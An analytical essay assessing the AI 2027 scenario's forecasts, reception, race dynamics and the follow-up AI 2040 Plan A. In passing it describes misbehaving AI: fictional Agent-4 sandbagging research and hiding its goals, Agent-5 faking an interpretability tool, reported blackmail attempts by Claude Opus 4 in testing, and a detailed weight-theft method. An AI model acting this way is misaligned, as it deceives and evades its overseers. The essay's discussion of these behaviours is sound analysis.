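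METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, comes closest to providing a measured multiplier. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the performance of released and unreleased models, reviewing computing and staffing data, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

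If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes total progress 2⁰·⁸ (about 1.7) times as fast. Lifland and colleagues reached the same figure in November and concluded that reality was five months ahead of AI 2027. The story's own formula for total progress, (*m* + 1)/2, gives a smaller lead. Under that formula, a speed of 1.7 implies a multiplier *m* of 2.4, which OpenBrain passes around the turn of the year, two or three months after the date of METR's assessment.

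METR's uncertainty is wide enough that either lead could disappear. Its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Attributing 80 per cent of that 1.4 acceleration to AI gives an AI speedup of about 1.3 times. OpenBrain reaches that speed in the first half of 2026, so reality would be several months behind the story. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which AI can most easily practise. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

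Still, METR had far better access than anyone who had estimated the speed-up before, and its finding fits what Anthropic has said. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating progress, which is met when progress is roughly twice as fast as the fastest earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

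Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses another finding, that METR saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs.) This supports the scenario's account of 2027 more than any test score does, but an 11-week search for bottlenecks can miss one that appears only when research moves several times faster.

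### Do independent checks agree?

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, so it chose what to count and how to weigh it. It limits this problem by publishing its spreadsheet, and anyone can look up a test score or a company's revenue. The research speed-up is harder to check because the authors estimate both the prediction's starting point and the result. One reader of the grading was surprised that the predictions scored so badly, having personally seen more progress than expected.

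Outside checks give a broadly similar picture. The maintainer of *AI 2027 Tracker*, who has no connection to the authors, sorted 53 of the story's predictions in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. Excluding the nine predictions that nobody could test yet raises the share to 61%, and excluding the 13 "emerging" ones too raises it to 87%. A reader could quote any of these figures as the scenario's success rate. The check is only partly independent, because the maintainer uses the authors' own grading as a reference point and hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency.

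The maintainer's main conclusion is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The leading example is Mythos, which is about a year ahead of Agent-2. But finding thousands of vulnerabilities is itself a capability, so the pattern may only show that AI has improved faster at hacking than at some other skills.

An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found in October 2025 that the mid-2025 predictions had come true about a month late. Those predictions were made only four or five months ahead. Taking five months to make four months of predicted progress is 80% of the predicted pace, which would delay the start of takeoff by about five months. The check also relied on a revised version of OSWorld and on a SWE-bench score of 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved by making several attempts at each problem.

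Epoch AI's survey shows why accurate short-term forecasts of test scores are weak evidence for longer-term predictions. People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the scores almost as well as people who expected this later. Both groups extended the same trends, but they disagree about what happens after the trends have continued for longer. A reader of Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which things carry on normally until early 2027 and one in which everything suddenly changes, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second.

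Forecasting revenue was harder. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. AI 2027 expected $18 billion for the leading company alone and was only slightly too low. The comparison flatters AI 2027 a little, because the survey had given people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even from the right figure, though, tripling in a year would have given only $19.2 billion. (Epoch AI wrote up the survey together with the AI Futures Project, and many respondents already expected rapid progress, so this wasn't a contest between the authors and sceptics.)

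### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. Lifland's median date for AGI went from 2031 at publication to 2035 in November 2025, after corrections to the timelines model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because time horizons were growing faster. The August update made only small changes. At that point Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028.

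METR's assessment was the main reason for the November change. Under the authors' most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by then. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and both may be partly true. The authors mostly attribute the mismatch to the model. They also tried simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, but several of these depend on Anthropic's figures about itself.

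Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, remains less convinced. Patel hosted a discussion between him and Kokotajlo in late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and gives more than a 50% chance of AIs being better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives around a 20% chance of AIs reaching that level before 2029, and his median date for full automation of AI research is 2040.

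Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether better AIs could keep improving AI very quickly with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AIs do the research. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which supports Kokotajlo's case. But this can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout. A doubling of speed is also compatible with Erdil's view if further improvements soon become much harder to find.

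Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027 that should be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

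## Who read AI 2027, and what did it change?

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, almost none of its predictions had come due, so its first readers couldn't check it against results. Many more people read it than its authors had expected. Lifland told Filan that the attention was around his 90th percentile, meaning he would have given about a one in ten chance of that much or more.

### How it spread

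Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* visited Kokotajlo and Lifland in Berkeley the week before publication. His column, which also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), introduced AI 2027 to a general audience as "rigorously researched science fiction". Alexander announced it to his readers on Astral Codex Ten, and he and Kokotajlo recorded a three-hour interview with Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *Times* podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

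In a round-up of the first few weeks, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to its website and 166,000 views of the Patel interview. The visitor count doesn't show how many people reached either ending of the scenario, which runs to 71 pages as a PDF. Many people probably learned the story second-hand, for instance through the YouTube channel AI Explained or a page-by-page video recap that drew 575 comments. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA* that he wrote or co-wrote the round-up, so the authors chose which of their critics to feature, though they featured a good number.

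Chinese media covered AI 2027 within a day of its release, often leaving out China's role in the story. The technology outlet Xinzhiyuan published a summary on 4 April, which the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper also carried. The summary's timeline omitted DeepCent, the stolen model and the race between the United States and China. Writers and editors may have made the cuts out of caution rather than on official orders, since the AI 2027 website stayed accessible in China even though the Chinese government falls in one ending. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views. Many users there objected to the story's treatment of China as the antagonist, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A complete Chinese translation, produced by an AI, had 105 views.

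### What admirers and critics said

The foreword to AI 2027 includes an endorsement from Yoshua Bengio, who "highly" recommends reading the scenario because "this type of content can help notice important questions", and adds that nobody has a crystal ball. He doesn't say that superintelligence by 2027 is likely, or that either ending is. He had also commented on drafts, so he wasn't an outside reader. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, called AI 2027 "quite a masterpiece" but thought its authors should worry more about the near term.

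Team members also gave a talk at OpenAI, which Kokotajlo had left a year earlier because he thought it was acting recklessly. The talk suggests that some staff were curious, but it isn't evidence that the company accepted the forecast. Lifland said the reaction was mostly positive, and some of the praise came from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. Roose was one of them. He expected powerful AI soon, but doubted that a superhuman coder would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence.

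Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15% to 17%. The AI Futures Project replied that the compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a one-off 17% rise in cost would set a company back about six weeks (ln(1.17)/ln(4) = 0.11 years). The project conceded that a full recession might affect the scenario's dates more.

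A reader called Yitzi answered with a rival scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The authors agreed that this could happen. If each shock has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The authors give this as one reason their median dates were later than the story's. The chance of all three, as in Yitzi's version, would be under 3%.

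Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued that AI progress tends to slow itself down. As AI spreads, nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, customers use chips that researchers need, and the public pushes back. The AI Futures Project replied that most of the acceleration in its scenario happens before AI has spread that far. Leicht had expected this reply, and argued that investors and governments won't keep supporting AI companies that have no successful products. The project thinks private demonstrations would satisfy investors for a year, and cites Safe Superintelligence, which reached a valuation of $30 billion without making a product. But in the scenario, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026 alone, so Safe Superintelligence's valuation is weak evidence that investors would pay for a secret intelligence explosion.

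AI 2027 also invited sceptics to bet. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit agreed to pay $800 if, by April 2028, AI 2027 has proved as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, and to receive $100 if it hasn't. Kulveit can expect to profit only if the chance of having to pay is below one in nine.

Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's essay on AI 2027, mostly liked the scenario but doubted much of its politics. He expected several companies to race closely and to release models as capable as Agent-3, and he thought the authors were wrong to assume that the Trump administration's AI policy would be sane and predictable. The authors now also expect a close race. On policy, they replied that the administration could take good advice about AI, since it had just stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China. The administration reversed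 that decision about three months later, which supports Harms. Harms also expected the public to like AI companies more than it does in the story. The authors replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24%, and polls in 2026 have mostly supported their view.

The host of AI Explained, who goes by Philip, thought the public would react more strongly to AIs that could hack on their own. The authors stood by their prediction that, before the leak, only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll. They noted that climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1% the month before. Philip also argued that an AI could excel on public tests and still lack knowledge that only a few specialists or companies hold and would have good reason to ration.

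Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Roose that the forecast didn't "seem to be grounded in scientific evidence". His criticism is hard to test because Roose's column doesn't quote him on any particular prediction. The errors that critics later found in the timelines model partly support it, but it applies less well to the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, which mostly extended measured trends.

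Roose warned that a writer who dramatises predictions can slide into apocalyptic fantasy, or miss duller outcomes in which AI generally behaves well and causes little trouble. AI 2027 is open to the second criticism, since even its hopeful ending includes an AI that schemes against its makers, a coup in China and a world government under American control.

Another objection is that the scenario serves the interests of AI companies. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reads it as a variation on an OpenAI business plan because it promises enormous returns to whichever company is ahead. That would not make the scenario inaccurate, and the leading company in it also builds the AI that kills everyone.

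Presenting a forecast as fiction can also make it easy for readers who find the story interesting but the forecast hard to believe to remember it as a thought experiment. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, told subscribers that the authors were open about AI 2027 being less a forecast than a thought experiment, but its foreword gives predictive accuracy as the goal. Lifland rejected titotal's view that this kind of exercise has little value.

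### The stories about a delay

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his predicted date for the end of the world further into the future. The *Guardian* opened its article, which the *Irish Examiner* also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, by saying he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The business magazine *Inc* went further, claiming in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In *AI 2027*, humanity dies three years later than that, and only in one of the two endings. Lifland told Filan that even if a misaligned AI took over, he thought it was less than 50% likely to kill everyone, and that many of his co-authors had put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

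The AI Futures Project published a list of errors by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Most had compared the old mode with a new median. They had also mistaken the default forecast on the project's new website for Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's later estimates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. *Inc*'s story gave 2034 as his new date for superintelligence, which made the change look like seven years.

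The authors are partly to blame. They put the year in the title, and Lifland accepts that this helped fix attention on it. In Roose's launch column, Kokotajlo also predicted without qualification that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", although his own median was already 2028. Someone who read only that column would reasonably have taken 2027 as a firm forecast.

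The coverage did describe a real change of mood. In the *Guardian*'s *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said many other people had pushed their dates back over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. The AI 2027 team, at least, began moving its dates earlier again in the spring. New readers were also still discovering the scenario. Nine months after it came out, *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post from the same month as the *Guardian* article, introduced it as something a group of experts "have released".

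### Did it change anyone's mind?

The weakest sign of a forecast's influence is that people read it. Stronger signs, in increasing order, are that they cite it, change an argument because of it, or change a decision because of it.

AI 2027's best-known reader is JD Vance, the American Vice President. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat released a conversation with Kokotajlo about the scenario, *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Interesting Times, 2025). Douthat's interview with Vance appeared within days, and Pethokoukis reprints the relevant part. Vance was listing his worries, including a world with no cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account was safe. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he said, and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He named neither AI 2027 nor Kokotajlo, but hardly anything else fits the description.

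Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance said he had read the scenario, but he didn't say what he thought of it or whether it had changed his mind. American officials had worried about losing a technological race to China for years before it came out, so he could have given the same answer about a pause without reading AI 2027. He did treat a pause as a serious question instead of dismissing it, possibly because of the scenario, but there is no record of what he would have said a month earlier.

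His other remarks show little sign of it. When Douthat asked in the same interview how people would cope with feeling obsolete, Vance replied that productivity was good. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* called this answer more typical of a venture capitalist than of a politician from Ohio. By September 2026 he sounded more uneasy. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he saw "dark spiritual things" in some uses of AI and called asking it for marital advice "kind of satanic". Earlier that year he had told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. But he has also argued against "excessive regulation". None of his worries here is about AIs that automate AI research and turn on their makers.

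Pethokoukis is a better example of someone whose argument the scenario shaped. He wrote that Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in testing had made him think about AI 2027. He argued that governments should think through such scenarios as they once wargamed nuclear confrontations, and that the powers developing AI should start talking to one another as soon as possible. He also suggested a public exercise in which politicians, judges and military leaders would act out the arrival of AGI. But he did not adopt the scenario's caution about speed. He opposed a pre-emptive pause and wanted American companies to keep pushing forward, with federal rules that would override state laws.

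AI 2027 did less to get other people writing scenarios than the team had hoped. Lifland told Filan that some people submitted rival scenarios, but that these were less exciting than the team had wanted, especially given how much attention AI 2027 received. The size of the prizes may be part of the reason, since the team spent over a year on its own scenario and $2,500 would pay for very little of that work.

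The tabletop exercises have exposed congressional staffers to the same ideas, but many of the games came before the scenario, so they are weak evidence of its influence. The AI Futures Project used its round-up to invite more people from AI policy to play. Some players may well change their views, but attendance alone isn't evidence that they do.

The decisions that most clearly changed were the authors' own. Peter Johnson and titotal led them to correct their timelines model, and the newspaper stories led them to change the default forecast on their website. Lifland also thinks people are entering AI safety because of AI 2027, and that they probably understand the danger more clearly than if they had entered the field another way. This is his impression, and he gave Filan no numbers.

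Some government policies resemble parts of AI 2027, but other causes could explain them. California now requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally, and OpenBrain's internal models are the ones that cause the trouble in the scenario. However, California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill in 2024, before AI 2027 was published, though the governor vetoed it. In July 2026, Axios wrote that the Trump administration "just came around to the idea of AI safety". Three months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability would be enough to alarm a government even without AI 2027.

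By then the authors had published *AI 2040*, their plan for a slower path to superintelligence, and much of the discussion had moved on to it. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, calls it the "buzzy continuation" of AI 2027. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, still mention that Vance read the original when they introduce it. Kokotajlo has also found a use for AI 2027 that doesn't depend on its dates. On a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security, he said that people who expect humanity to muddle through should have to explain how, and offered AI 2027 as one picture of what that might look like. He doesn't seem to expect politicians to adopt *AI 2040*, but he told Axios it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

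## Could the story encourage the race it warns against?

A forecast can help bring about what it describes. If American officials finish AI 2027 believing that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world, they may speed up, and China may speed up in response. Its authors address this complaint in a footnote, quoted in a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. They write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they deny doing so and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Their denial is about their intentions, and the story could still have this effect on its readers, who include an American Vice President.

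### What in the story favours racing

The story makes a small lead in AI very valuable. In August 2027, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and China's leaders conclude that small differences in AI will soon become critical military gaps. In the slowdown ending they turn out to be right, since America's stronger AI wins most of the resources in space and helps to topple China's government. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning, because a lead of a year or two achieves little if the winner stands by while its rival catches up. AI 2027 unintentionally gives them an answer. In the race ending, however, the lead doesn't help Americans, because America's AI is misaligned and everyone dies.

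China is also close behind America for much of 2027, and it steals Agent-2. AI 2027 describes the theft in detail. Attackers with an insider's credentials copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and finish within two hours. A reader might conclude that America has to move faster, although China can steal Agent-2 only because OpenBrain built it before it could protect it, and moving faster would have given China a better model to steal. America also turns China down twice, when it seeks an arms control treaty in August and when it offers major concessions for a pause in November.

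Human diplomats reach no deal in either ending, and superintelligent AIs arrange both treaties that governments sign. An official could easily decide that negotiating before such AIs exist is a waste of time. AI 2027 doesn't present an earlier deal as impossible, though. Both countries in the story are already working on ways to check for cheating, and thescenario describes the main obstacle as political rather than technical. It also treats the President's refusal to negotiate as a mistake, but a reader who expects real presidents to make the same mistake may still give up on diplomacy.

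AI 2027 portrays AI companies as immensely powerful. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by February 2028, and even the heads of its defeated American competitors get seats on the committee that may rule the world. Executives and investors who discount the danger would find much to like in this. The story is much less flattering about the executives' judgment, since in the race ending they mistake Agent-4's better concealment for better behaviour.

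Telling the future month by month can also make it feel settled. Both endings reach superintelligence, about four months apart, and nobody in either decides not to build it, so the branch point offers less choice than it seems to. In the story, the tech industry and the intelligence agencies call AGI inevitable, and Congress doesn't believe them. City Journal accuses the AI Futures Project of selling inevitability too, but to justify heavy regulation. Critics can therefore agree that the story makes the future seem fixed and still expect it to push policy in opposite directions.

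AI 2027 itself contains a self-fulfilling prophecy. China's hawks warn the General Secretary of a growing race, and he responds by joining it, which makes their warning much more accurate.

### When is racing the best reply?

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or go slowly. To each country, controlling superintelligence alone is worth 100, sharing it by agreement is worth 70, living under the other's control is worth 20, and losing control to the AIs is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. These invented values give one country the following expected payoffs:

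| Its choice | Its rival's choice | The winner keeps control | A rushed win has an 80% chance of ending in loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 70 | 70 |
| Race | Slow | 100 | 20 |
| Slow | Race | 20 | 4 |
| Race | Race | 60 | 12 |

If the winner always keeps control, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 70 if the rival goes slowly, and 60 instead of 20 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 60 each, although they would each get 70 if both went slowly.

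With an 80% chance of losing control, racing against a slow rival yields only 20, while going slowly yields 70. Going slowly is the better choice against a slow rival whenever the risk is above 30%. But against a rival that is already racing, racing yields 12 and going slowly yields 4, because holding back alone doesn't make the rival's AI safer. Going slowly would be better only if a second racer made the race much more dangerous. If it raised the risk from 80% to 95%, racing would yield 3, less than the 4 from going slowly. Fear of losing control is therefore not always enough to stop a race, because each country also needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back.

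AI 2027 encourages two beliefs, that winning the AI race is far better than losing it and that a rushed win ends in disaster. Its American leaders mostly act on the first. A reader could do the same, since the rivalry over chips and stolen secrets resembles the news, while the disaster depends on hidden goals in an AI that doesn't exist yet.

The slowdown ending makes it even easier to take only half of the lesson. America spends about three months repairing its AI, returns to the race and wins. A hawk could accept all of this and conclude that a short delay is enough to make racing safe. Summaries omit even more. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes an ending in which "AI safety regulations lead to beneficent AGI", which leaves out the merger of six companies' AI projects, the secret bargain and the luck. Vance's answer about a pause covered only the case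 where America slows and China races.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, has tried to reassure people who care mainly about beating China. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would reduce that advantage by perhaps 1% or 2%. That is a good argument for those rules, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown like the one in the story, which uses up OpenBrain's entire lead. Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want one that also binds China.

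### What has race rhetoric done so far?

Researchers worried about talk of an AI race well before AI 2027. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper in which Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of risks from the race narrative as well as from an actual race. The 2019 paper argues that thinking in terms of a race makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely, whether or not the race is real.

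Some researchers doubt that the United States and China are racing at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analysis that calls their race for dominance largely a fiction. The analysis argues that a race needs two competitors trying to win, but almost all the strongest talk of one comes from the West, where American companies are really racing one another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite newer work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues on technology companies' part in the narrative, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but that an American rush to build it could provoke China into doing so. They add that a race could end in three kinds of disaster: a rival could win it, it could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI.

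The rhetoric has become an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that America should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Lawfare describes similar arguments from lobbyists who wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, and objects that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. AI 2027 also describes such copying, but its superintelligence looks very much like a finish line. This doesn't prove that the rhetoric changed anyone's position, because people who already opposed regulation may have found China a useful argument.

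Washington was already talking about a race before AI 2027 came out. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, the head of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". AI 2027 was published more than two months later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, mentions AI 2027 alongside statements by supporters of a race, but notes that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one.

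Race rhetoric has also continued despite a change of tone in the industry. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* assessed new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. That month, Rendall and colleagues note, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Earlier arms races show how badly governments can misjudge a rival. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but the American project continued. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs soon showed that America was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Suspicion is sometimes justified, though. The Soviet Union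 signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Misjudgments about AI could last longer than belief in the missile gap did because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

No study appears to have isolated AI 2027's effect on its readers, so it is unclear how many remember the rivalry but forget the extinction. An experiment could randomly assign people to read the story only up to the vote, with one ending, or with both endings, and then ask whether they would support a treaty or a faster American programme.

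### Could AIs learn from the story?

Another worry is that AIs will imitate the story. Language models train on public text, which now includes AI 2027 and much commentary on it, so a model might learn from Agent-4 how a powerful AI is supposed to behave. AI 2027 itself says that science fiction "tropes" seem to get into real AI behaviour.

In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, stories about admirable AIs improved Claude's behaviour, so stories about badly behaved AIs could plausibly make it worse.

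But in those experiments the researchers deliberately trained the models on documents they had chosen, and they weren't testing AI 2027. The scenario is 71 pages long, perhaps 50,000 tokens, so one copy would make up one part in 200 million of a 10-trillion-token training set. Even with many copies and summaries, it would add little to decades of fiction about treacherous machines.

The practical detail in AI 2027 may matter more than its gloomy plot. Agent-4 quietly underperforms on research that might expose it, and Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts. A model that was already misaligned could use such ideas even if it wasn't imitating the story's AIs. Developers could remove the scenario from their training data, but AI 2027 itself suggests that this has limits. OpenBrain deletes mentions of "honeypots" (staged opportunities to misbehave), but its AIs still guess that people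 are using them, perhaps partly because the mentions are missing. Keeping such details from the public would do more harm than good, since safety researchers can use them to decide what to test for.

### The authors' replies

The authors' main defence is that a forecast should be honest. If they had made China less threatening or a treaty easier for fear of readers' reactions, nobody could have relied on the result. This is a strong defence of their predictions but a weaker one of their presentation, since they chose a dramatic story partly to reach more people.

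They can also argue that withholding the forecast would have left the decisions to insiders. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and are going ahead anyway, perhaps because each trusts himself more than his rivals. If that is right, the people best able to race did not need AI 2027 to give them the idea, and not publishing it would mostly have kept everyone else uninformed. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that he thinks the scenario's popularity "helped advance" the discussion.

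The critic SE Gyges doubts that the authors are so independent of the insiders. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety, but Gyges argues that this shows only one serious disagreement with the company, and that Kokotajlo may still share most of its assumptions.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo and colleagues answer this charge most fully by offering a better plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they published on 9 July 2026 after working on it for most of a year. It is another detailed scenario, but they want governments to carry this one out, and they predict only what would happen if governments did. They chose the format partly to test the plan, because they think most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed.

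In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and the agreement delays it until 2040. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the main steps:

1. Each country declares its AI chips.
2. The world stops training new models, probably by allowing the chips only to run existing ones.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

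Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Under the proposed deal, dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders, and they would all advance slowly together. The deal also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", the threat that a country would lose its AI chips if it cheated.

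Plan A responds to most of the ways in which AI 2027 might encourage a race. A company that publishes its algorithms can't easily keep a lead, and spies have much less to steal from it. People make the deal before superintelligence exists. Alexander also wants readers to be able to imagine a good outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he asks what it would take for the arrival of AI to rank with D-Day among America's finest hours, and suggests it's a problem if readers can't picture an answer.

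The payoffs above show why the plan needs both inspection and a threat. Take a government that isn't worried about losing control of AI. If it secretly races while its rival goes slowly, it gets 100. If the rival finds out and races too, it gets 60. Cheating has a higher expected payoff than the 70 from cooperation unless the rival has at least a 75% chance of finding out. If the rival would instead respond by destroying the government's chips, leaving it with 20, a 37.5% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. A harsh penalty can therefore make up for imperfect inspection, but only if the threat is believable, and carrying it out could start the war the deal is meant to prevent.

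Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors can detect a violation but can't give either country a reason to keep the deal as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. The two sides would still have to trust each other's first declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. The plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, and Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

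*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan doesn't say how the countries would make decisions together. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thinks openness and the threat to chips would be a significant improvement even if governments had to improvise everything else. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know who could order it to stop training a model.

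Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, complained that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the exact opposite is true, and describes criticism from Tom Davidson and others as more constructive. Another critic finds too little structure in the plan.

Other readers were more favourable. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it the most comprehensive vision available of how things could go well even if alignment is very difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the authors are too optimistic about some things, but that the plan would remain viable even if the economic effects were much smaller than they expect. He listed the ten most common objections, but these did not cover a large share of the responses he had received.

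The team has since moved on to more conventional lobbying. According to Timewell (2026), the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

Csaba Tóth, commenting on the launch announcement, pointed out that the plan requires political leaders to have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. Tóth thinks most politicians see the two as unrelated. If so, the authors have to convince governments that the race is real before they can persuade them to stop it, and a government that accepts only the first part may decide to speed up its own AI development.
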